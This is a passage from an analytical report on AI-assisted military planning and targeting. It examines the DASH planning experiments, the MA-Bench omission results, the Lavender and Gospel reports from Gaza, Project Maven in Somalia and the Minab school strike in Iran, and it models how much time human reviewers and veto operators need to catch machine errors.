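StrikeView, the MIT planning tool, matched items on two lists. Newer tools, many of them built on language models, draft courses of action, which outline how a force could carry out a mission, including the units, timing and supporting aircraft. Developers want to take this further, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on one such product and on persistent worries about who governs the software agents inside it.

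The best-known tests took place in Las Vegas in 2025, in a US Air Force series called DASH. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff in the second experiment took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather, which makes them harder for less expert staff to catch. Software teams had only two weeks to build the tools, which were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

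In the third experiment, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's, which took them about 19 minutes, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. The gap is real, but the conditions somewhat favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems involving several services and put them under stress. The winning company had cleaned up all the data beforehand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

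The reported mistake in the second experiment came from weather, which the third experiment did not fully include either. Organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making that kind of mistake.

### Too many options

Tools can generate options faster than experts can check them. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The U.S. Air Force mentions one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid, and an expert who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300.

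Nobody will do that in a battle, so another program has to cut the 300 to a handful. A tool that appears to widen a commander's choice then relies on the same filtering and ranking as the Tomahawk display, with far more material out of sight. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) shows how this can work, comparing several methods on 50 invented scenarios. One method generates eight candidate plans and returns only the highest-scoring one. In another, five software agents propose plans, other agents attack the plans, and an adjudicating agent then revises the top two and picks one.

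The researchers measured how much the candidate plans differed from one another, how widely their quality varied, and how much worse the selected plan was than the best alternative. The published DASH figures give speed and the share of viable plans, but none of these three measures. Ten plans could all count as viable even if they were the same air strike from slightly different directions.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a system that compares plans in simulated battles and recommends one. Its display would show how the software reached each predicted outcome and in which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage. This would help a commander judge the plans on the screen, but it would not reveal a plan that the software never generated.

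### What the drafts leave out

Omissions begin before anyone writes a plan, during mission analysis, when staffs read the orders and intelligence and set out the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models on this step, using ten fictional crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by planning experts. Most of the team works for Scale AI, which also sells planning software.

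The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs contained the required point 58% of the time when a document stated it outright, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer a planning judgement. About 60% of the failures were omissions. Fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported content, although each brief also contained about four mistakes from a separate list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

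In one scenario, a table in the documents named seven partner governments. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote "willing regional partners" instead of naming them. A commander could read that phrase without suspecting that anything was missing, and then consider plans that used the wrong countries' airfields or none. The models did worst at listing what a commander still needs to find out before deciding, supplying only 31% of the required points. The points they left out might have prompted someone to ask for another option.

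The benchmark has no human score for comparison because a planning team would need a week or more to write each brief. Tired staff officers may leave out just as much. A 3,000-word limit caused some of the omissions, and models scored higher without it, but real staff briefs also have to be short. Another language model graded the briefs and agreed only moderately with four human planners, about as well as they agreed with one another.

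A person working with the model may fill the gaps. In its publicity for Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning programme, Scale AI claims that teams using the software finished mission analysis 36% faster and produced work at least as good as that of control groups. *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats this and credits "a leading defense research organization", but doesn't name the organization, so it remains a vendor's claim. It is compatible with MA-Bench, which tested models alone. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH experiment, called some of the AI plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. People can supply the missing 20% only if they notice it is missing, and the flight-simulator results give little reason to expect that they will.

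### How the list frames the choice

Even a list of sound options can push a decision in one direction. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models, all now outdated, play governments in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets. They picked from a fixed menu of 30 actions, half of them attacks, and Drinkall acknowledges that this menu may have encouraged aggression.

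The experiment did not test people, but the same concern applies to them. A commander who asks what to do about a suspected launcher might receive three ways to strike it and no option to wait, watch or warn. All three may be lawful and workable, and the commander is free to reject them all, but the question is now how to attack rather than whether to.

Commanders traditionally guard against this by asking several people. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that this safeguard weakens when everyone relies on the same models. Their argument is theoretical, but a simple calculation illustrates it. Suppose each of three staffs has a 40% chance of overlooking an option. If they work independently, all three will overlook it about 6% of the time. If they all start from one draft that has the same 40% chance of omitting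 the option, and add nothing to it, all three will overlook it 40% of the time.

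## Approval before action: AI-nominated targets in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Under approval before action, a person is given one target and answers yes or no, whereas a commander who receives three plans can ask for a fourth. No attack happens without a yes, so the person is in the loop and the default protects whoever is at the target. Israel's army in Gaza and the US military in Iran have both used software that helps to nominate targets, or propose them for attack. Both insist that people make the final decision, and nobody has produced good evidence to the contrary. But how well approval works as a check depends on what the approver knows about the target, and much of that knowledge may come from the system that proposed it.

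### From data to strike

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. *The AI-enhanced kill chain*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, lists them: people identify a target, prepare forces, plan and order the attack, destroy the target and evaluate the result. Approval comes between identifying the target and giving the order. Armies organise this part differently, but in simplified form it has four stages. In an invented example, software nominates a warehouse as a militia's rocket store.

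To nominate a target, a program searches satellite images, intercepted calls, phone locations and old database entries. It gives the warehouse a high score because lorries linked to the militia have stopped there 11 times and a database lists the building as a store. The program then creates a file with coordinates, a category, a picture and perhaps the score.

An analyst opens the file and checks whether the category is right. If there is time, they can go back to the raw material and ask who owns the lorries or when somebody last updated the database.

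A military lawyer then considers whether a rocket store in that place is a lawful target. Specialists in civilian harm estimate how many people live and work nearby and how many of them the strike might kill. The lawyer and the specialists both start from the analyst's description.

Finally, a commander reads a summary and says yes or no.

| Stage | What the person sees | A mistake that could get through |
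|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Possibly nothing, if the program works alone | The database entry is five years old |
| Analyst's check | The file, and the raw data if there is time | The lorries have changed owners |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | The analyst's description, maps, population estimates | The building holds furniture |
| Commander's approval | A summary, the expected civilian deaths, the lawyer's advice | Any of these |

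The commander has the most authority but usually has the least evidence. If the database entry is out of date and nobody checks the information behind it, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander can all approve the warehouse as a target in good faith. The log will then list three human checks, although all three people relied on the same old entry.

An approval can also go out of date. Suppose the commander approves the strike on Monday for Thursday, and on Wednesday a family moves into the warehouse. The approval has changed the default from no strike to a strike, which now goes ahead unless somebody notices the family and withdraws the target. The three days work like a veto window, but without a countdown to remind anyone that they can still stop the attack.

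### Twenty seconds or half an hour

How much an analyst can find out depends mainly on the time available. In an illustrative case of 1,000 nominations, reviewing each for 20 seconds takes 5.6 person-hours in total, so one analyst could finish within a shift. Reviewing each for half an hour takes 500 person-hours, or a 12-hour shift for 42 people.

Suppose 10% of the nominations are wrong, and a reviewer catches one mistake in ten with a 20-second look and eight in ten with a half-hour check.

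| | 20 seconds each | Half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | 5.6 | 500 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by the analyst | 10 | 80 |
| Passed on for approval | 90 | 20 |

The longer check takes about 494 more hours and stops 70 more mistakes, which is about seven hours of an analyst's time per mistake. That seems worthwhile if the alternative is bombing the wrong house. The main obstacle is delay, because a rocket launcher may have moved before the half hour is up.

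Often nobody decides how long a check should take. The time available follows from the number of reviewers and the number of nominations:

time per nomination = (reviewers × hours worked) ÷ nominations

Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day have 240 hours between them, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 daily nominations. If better software raises the number to 4,000, they have 3.6 minutes for each, even though the rules haven't changed and a person still approves every target. To keep review times from shrinking, an army has to add reviewers or leave some nominations unused, and the second option is hard to defend during a war.

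Reviewers can also divide their time unequally. If 900 of the nominations are tanks in open country that need 20 seconds each, and 100 are houses that need half an hour each, the batch takes 55 hours. This works only if somebody can tell the easy cases from the hard ones without examining them all, and a house that a database wrongly lists as a barracks will look like an easy case.

### Lavender and the Gospel

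The figure of 20 seconds comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an article by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It described the Gospel, a system that marked buildings from which militants supposedly operated, and Lavender, which marked people by scoring Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

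Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved it for wide use. The people it wrongly marked included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had a phone that a militant had once used.

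On those figures, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Confirming that the target is a man would catch very few of these mistakes, because it rules out women but not men who aren't fighters, such as male police officers.

The officers also said that approvals could go out of date. Another system alerted them when a man marked as a target entered his home, and sometimes hours passed before the bomb fell. By then he might have left, while his family was still there.

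Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, concluded from +972's account that the people in the loop were "laundering algorithmic decisions". The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, argued that a 20-second assessment is not meaningful control over targeting.

The Israeli army rejected +972's account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

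In December 2024 Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post that after using up much of its prewar target bank, the army turned to the Gospel, which could quickly generate hundreds more targets. She also reported that senior officers argued about the quality of the intelligence and whether people scrutinised the recommendations enough. The army maintained that its tools made targeting more accurate and that an officer had to sign off on each recommendation.

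Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) draw on Dwoskin's account in *What is Human in Judgment?* and judge that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force.

The claim that reviewers spent 20 seconds on each name remains disputed. Unnamed officers support it with detailed testimony, but they may have described their own unit's practice rather than everyone's. The army denies the claim. A footnote by Kahn and colleagues supports the denial, but it relies on one newspaper article and says that the controversy is outside the scope of their paper. The army could largely settle the question by publishing how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

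Kahn and colleagues' point about confidence holds whichever side is right. One of +972's sources said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as an operative. That bar works like the detector's threshold. If commanders accept anyone whom the system rates as at least 90% likely to be a militant, and the ratings are accurate, up to one in ten of the people accepted will not be militants. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each file may find some of them. But if the reviewer only has to confirm that the person meets the standard, the review can work as the army intended and still pass nearly all the mistakes.

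Lowering an army's threshold for nominating targets can also shorten the check, because reviewers get more nominations and have less time for each one.

Kahn and colleagues mainly studied how future officers respond to advice. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target in a survey, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and algorithm aversion than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test. This suggests that training may help, although the researchers could not prove that training was the reason. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it does not show how the same cadets would respond after reviewing hundreds of nominated targets in one night.

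### Project Maven and the strikes in Somalia

The US system was much closer to cueing when it began. The Pentagon's Project Maven trained software on drone video to detect people and vehicles. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the military introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google, the project's first large technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

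A software cue can turn into a target, as happened during the 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, most American surveillance was on the compound when Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A man named Barakat later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

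If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody had to infer that the people in it were hostile, and the detection was no evidence of that. A commander during a raid may easily have read more into the detection, since a vehicle that appears on the screen as a detection already looks like part of the battle.

Shabibi then examined whether civilian harm in Somalia changed after Maven arrived, comparing Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there in the two years before December 2017 with those from the two years after. Airwars builds these records largely from local Somali media and social media as well as official statements. The Intercept also published the analysis, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those figures.

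| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times or more |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. If the minimum number of deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the minimum for 153 strikes would have been about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

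The evidence for a higher toll per strike is weaker. The shares being compared are one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, and one in five of 153, or about 31. By a rough calculation, a difference that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. Deaths per strike are even less reliable, because a single strike that kills many people can shift the average.

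The main difficulty, though, is that Maven arrived alongside other changes. Shortly before, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any software. The looser rules and the shift to more junior officers also changed the approval itself.

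The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused the increase, as the article acknowledges. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. Only the Pentagon has the records for a stronger test, which would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules in the same months.

The subtitle of the Intercept version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), makes the more defensible claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This counts against those who promote such systems as protection for civilians, but the confounding factors that prevent anyone from blaming Maven would also hide a moderate benefit.

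Manson reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Bot Mutiny reports that Palantir, when asked about the analysis, replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

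The counts are uncertain too. In The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars estimated that between 71 and 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, while the US military's Africa Command admitted only two deaths. The new analysis has at least 104 deaths in just four of those years, so Airwars must have added cases or changed how it counted. Later comparisons will be harder because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

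### The Maven Smart System in the Iran campaign

Maven has since grown from an object detector into a program that supports most of the steps leading to a strike. Palantir's Maven Smart System brings data from drones, satellites, radar and text reports into one display. Computer vision marks objects in the images, and the software combines them with intelligence records about places and units. It then helps staff assemble a list of proposed targets, which goes to reviewers and then to a commander, whose decision starts the strike.

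The system cues when it marks a vehicle and recommends when it puts a site on a proposed list. The strike itself needs approval. An officer who says that a person approves every strike is describing only this last stage.

Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The saving is impressive, but some of those 2,000 presumably did more than clerical work and might have recognised a building or questioned a date. If 20 people handle the targets that 2,000 once did, each has a hundred times as many to review.

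The US used this on a large scale in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the scholar Steven Feldstein said that what was new about the war was its scale, especially in targeting with Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has confirmed that it uses AI in various ways and said that humans make the final decisions to strike.

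### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including Just Security's of at least 165.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and had been active on social media for some time.

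In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. According to the investigation, officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore of CNN heard the same from two people briefed on the findings. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military beforehand. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

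The UN mission, by contrast, found that the United States had deliberately targeted the building, and it rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The two findings are compatible about what happened, because the missiles could have struck exactly where officers aimed them, at a building they mistook for part of the base. In that case the error was in the approval, not in the missiles' flight. Whether such an error makes the strike a war crime, as the mission found reasonable grounds to believe, depends partly on what the officers did to check.

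The AI's part is much less certain. The main allegations come from a Bloomberg investigation that cited people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes's account of the investigation, military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System then recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff allegedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

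| Claim | How well supported |
|---|---|
| Central Command used AI in the campaign | Its commander confirmed it |
| Officers used outdated information on the school | Several news organisations reported it from people briefed on the preliminary findings |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | Alleged by unnamed people involved in the internal review |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Alleged by the same people |
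| Maven ordered or launched the strike | Bloomberg did not report this, and the Pentagon says that commanders decide |
| People would have caught the error without Maven | Unknown |

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That fits everything else in the public record, but this was his assessment, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

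The last row of the table matters most for judging the technology. The false record existed before any software read it. A planner with a paper list could have chosen the same building because of it, and armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven probably made matters worse in two ways. It presented an old entry as a new recommendation, which may have looked like the result of a new analysis. It also cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for somebody to question the entry.

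The wall was visible from space and the website was public, so an analyst with half an hour and an internet connection would have had a good chance of discovering the school. Someone who saw only the label, the coordinates and Maven's recommendation would have had almost no chance. Nobody has disclosed how long anyone looked at this target or what information they had. The civilian-harm review, in which someone is supposed to ask who is inside, was also missing.

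Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts get more information from public sources, and Central Command has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The refresh is probably the most useful change for a case like Minab, because someone must recheck an old approval or record.

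The automatic flags may catch the next school listed as a target, but analysts may come to treat a target without a flag as safe to approve, much as the students in the flight simulator overlooked events that their aid did not announce. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases on its own, so if nobody corrects a wrong entry at its source, the same building can appear on another list.

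### The September hearing and the Pentagon's answers

On 12 March, within two weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members, held a hearing on military AI. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses and no Pentagon official. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

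Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has helped to make, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The objection is a good one because it holds even if a person approves every strike, as the Pentagon assures. That person may still have too little time or evidence to find a mistake. Three months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, had warned that militaries are rapidly adopting AI to help choose targets and weapons and judge how much civilian harm to accept. According to Bloomberg, no specialist had assessed civilian harm for the school in Minab.

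Outside the hearing, Pentagon officials have stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide whether to strike, The Yeshiva World reports. This addresses the fear that a machine will attack on its own, which is also at issue in the Pentagon's separate dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It does not answer the House Democrats' question about how the school came to be a target. The word "select" is as ambiguous here as it is in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so officials can truthfully say that a commander selected a site that Maven had put on the list.

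The investigation could answer the question, but it remains unpublished. The military began it in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked for its status and a publication date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections. A week after the elections, *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), from the Quaker lobbying group Friends Committee on National Legislation, still described the investigation as ongoing.

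Even a willing investigator might struggle. When journalists and campaigners earlier pressed the department about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. To find out, the military would have to record where each target nomination came from, what each reviewer opened, how long they spent on it and how often they rejected a target.

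## Limited time to veto: how the countdown works and when it fails

If the operator does nothing during a veto window, the strike goes ahead, whereas a system that requires approval before action would not strike. The people at the target are protected from a mistaken strike only if the operator spots the mistake and stops the attack in time.

### Where the seconds go

Suppose a drone's software mistakes a mobile crane for a rocket launcher and starts a 10-second countdown to firing. The operator can still save the crane's driver by vetoing the strike, but several things use up the 10 seconds. The times below are illustrative.

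| Part of the window | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in the link | The picture takes half a second to reach the operator, and the cancel command takes half a second to reach the drone | 1 |
| Noticing | The operator looks up from another screen and sees the countdown | 2 |
| Understanding | The operator finds the truck in the picture and sees a hook and cable where the rockets should be | 3 |
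| Deciding | The operator judges that the doubt is strong enough to stop the attack | 2 |
| Stopping | The operator finds the right cancel button and presses it | 1 |

That leaves one second to spare, which a question from a colleague would use up. The clock on the screen also overstates the time left to cancel, because the picture is half a second old and the command takes another half second to arrive. A cancel pressed when the clock shows less than one second therefore comes too late.

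Even experts with no countdown can fail to reach a decision. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a simulated incident in which an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude while other traffic approached. The group first considered taking control of every incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then sending a warning. It found a reason against each option, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

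Dekker and Woods called this a double bind. People have little evidence to justify intervening early, but if they wait for more, they may have no time left to act on it. The group was small and the study exploratory, but the drone operator has the same problem. After two seconds the operator has only a feeling that the truck looks odd, and by the time the hook is clearly visible, the missile may already have been fired.

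### What an extra second buys

A simple model shows how the length of the window affects the chance of stopping a wrongful attack:

chance of a timely veto = d × Φ((ln(T − L) − ln m) / s)

T is the length of the window and L is the delay in the link, so the operator has T − L to respond. The median response time, from the start of noticing to the press of the button, is m, and the spread of response times on a logarithmic scale is s. The logarithm (ln) suits response times because they can't fall below zero, but some people take three times as long as usual. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, which here is the share of responses that are fast enough. The chance that the operator would spot the error given unlimited time is d.

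Suppose d is 80%, m is 8 seconds, s is 0.5 and L is 1 second. About two thirds of responses then take between 5 and 13 seconds. The first results column in this table uses these values, and each of the other columns changes one of them.

| Window | Original values | Link delay of 3 seconds | Median response of 4 seconds | Operator can spot 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7% | Under 1% | 40% | 8% |
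| 10 seconds | 47% | 32% | 76% | 56% |
| 15 seconds | 69% | 63% | 80% | 83% |
| 20 seconds | 77% | 75% | 80% | 91% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 79% | 80% | 95% |

Lengthening the veto window from 5 to 10 seconds raises the chance of a timely veto by 40 percentage points. Going from 30 seconds to a minute would add less than one point, because nearly everyone who will spot the error has done so by then. Beyond 30 seconds, only better detection helps, for example through a sharper picture or a second source of information. With a 5-second window, better detection adds about one point, while halving the response time adds 33.

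The model breaks the simple calculation for the warship that faced an unidentified aircraft into parts. Φ is the chance that the operator decides in time, written as *r* in that calculation, and d is the chance that the decision is right. With the original values, 53% of wrongful attacks go ahead when the operator has 10 seconds to veto.

If d, the probability that the operator detects an error, is low, a longer countdown cannot make a veto likely. In Skitka's flight simulator, students followed the aid's wrong directions 65% of the time. If drone operators likewise caught only 35% of errors, the chance that they would veto a wrong recommendation could not exceed 35%, even with an hour-long countdown.

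The numbers going into the model are invented, but road safety researchers have used a similar approach. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* presents a model of how a driver's awareness builds up after the car hands back control, and checks it against an experiment with animated clips of traffic. A designer of a veto window would need similar data from trained operators on how quickly they respond and how often they are right.

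Such trials would have to use the real system, because the automation can change the response time. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series of US Air Force experiments on controlling several drones. In one, people took longer to plan routes when the automation did more of the work, because they spent time checking an aid that they knew was imperfect. Careful operators should make these checks, but a designer who assumes that more automation means faster decisions will set the countdown too short for them to do so.

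The model also ignores mistaken vetoes. An operator who cancels everything would stop all wrongful attacks, along with all the justified ones.

### Choosing what silence means

Some countdowns will end before the operator has decided, however long the window is. The designer therefore has to choose whether the system will then act without a response or wait for one.

Let *p* be the probability that the target is wrong in these undecided cases. Let W be the cost of a wrongful engagement and M the cost of a missed one. Acting on silence costs *p* × W on average, because harm follows only if the target is wrong. Waiting costs (1 − *p*) × M, because harm follows only if the target is right. Acting is therefore better when

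*p* / (1 − *p*) < M / W

In words, the odds that the target is wrong must be lower than the harm from a missed engagement divided by the harm from a wrongful one. Three invented cases show how much the answer can vary.

| Situation | M / W | Act on silence only if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles are approaching a warship on an empty sea | 10 | 91% |
| An unidentified aircraft is approaching the ship near a civil air route | 1/5 | 17% |
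| A drone is circling a parked truck and can come back tomorrow | 1/100 | 1% |

In the first case, the ship should fire unless the target is almost certainly harmless, because firing by mistake wastes an interceptor, while failing to fire at a real threat may sink the ship. In the third case, a veto window makes sense only if the software is nearly always right. If it misidentifies 5% of trucks, the drone should wait for approval.

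The rule does not include the length of the window. Short time is the usual argument for a veto window, but it therefore justifies one only if missing the target would also do enough harm, as it usually would when missiles are approaching.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) make a similar distinction in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. They think a veto system can work well for shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to going out of control, but can be dangerous in military command, where the situation is much more uncertain. The rule explains the difference. For the reactor, M is far larger than W, because a missed shutdown could cause a disaster while an unnecessary one loses some electricity.

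Airline pilots seem to reason similarly. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 pilots, who strongly preferred automation that asks for consent, mainly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards a veto when the task was less critical, time was short or their workload was high. The shift for less critical tasks fits the rule, because a wrong action then does little harm. Short time and high workload make silence more likely, but do not by themselves justify acting on it.

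The right value for *p* is the software's error rate in cases where the operator is still undecided when the countdown reaches zero. That rate can be higher than the overall error rate, because operators probably answer quickly when everything fits and hesitate when something doesn't, such as a supposed attacker that is climbing. Suppose the ship's software is wrong about 5% of all the aircraft it labels hostile near the air route, but about 20% of those on which the operator is still undecided at zero. The ship should wait, because 20% is above the 17% threshold. Using the 5% figure would wrongly favor acting on silence. A navy can estimate the rate for undecided cases only by recording unanswered countdowns in exercises and checking afterwards what the targets were.

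### Several countdowns at once

One of the main reasons for a veto window is to let one person supervise several weapons. If several 30-second countdowns run at the same time, the operator has to split those 30 seconds among them.

Suppose four drones start 30-second countdowns at the same moment, and the operator spends 8 seconds checking each one before moving to the next. With the model's original values, the chance of vetoing a wrongful attack is 80% for the first drone, 78% for the second and 67% for the third. It falls to 14% for the fourth because only 5 usable seconds are left. If exactly one of the four targets is wrong and the operator has no indication which, the chance of stopping that attack is about 60%. A fifth drone would fire before the operator had looked at it.

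The decline is slow at first and then sudden, so a trial with three drones could give a navy or air force false confidence about using four. The operator may also have no way to know that the most doubtful target is last in the queue.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, set out a formula for how many vehicles one person can handle:

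number of vehicles = NT / (IT + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can operate alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can handle five. Waiting time is how long a drone needs help while the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed. If these waits average 12 seconds, the number falls to about three.

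*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* found that waits caused by lost situation awareness reduced the number of drones a person could handle by 36%, even in a highly automated veto system. Drones in such a system carry on unless someone stops them, which should shorten the waits. The automation took over the routine commands, but people still had to keep track of what four or five aircraft were doing.

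### The MIT experiment with four drones

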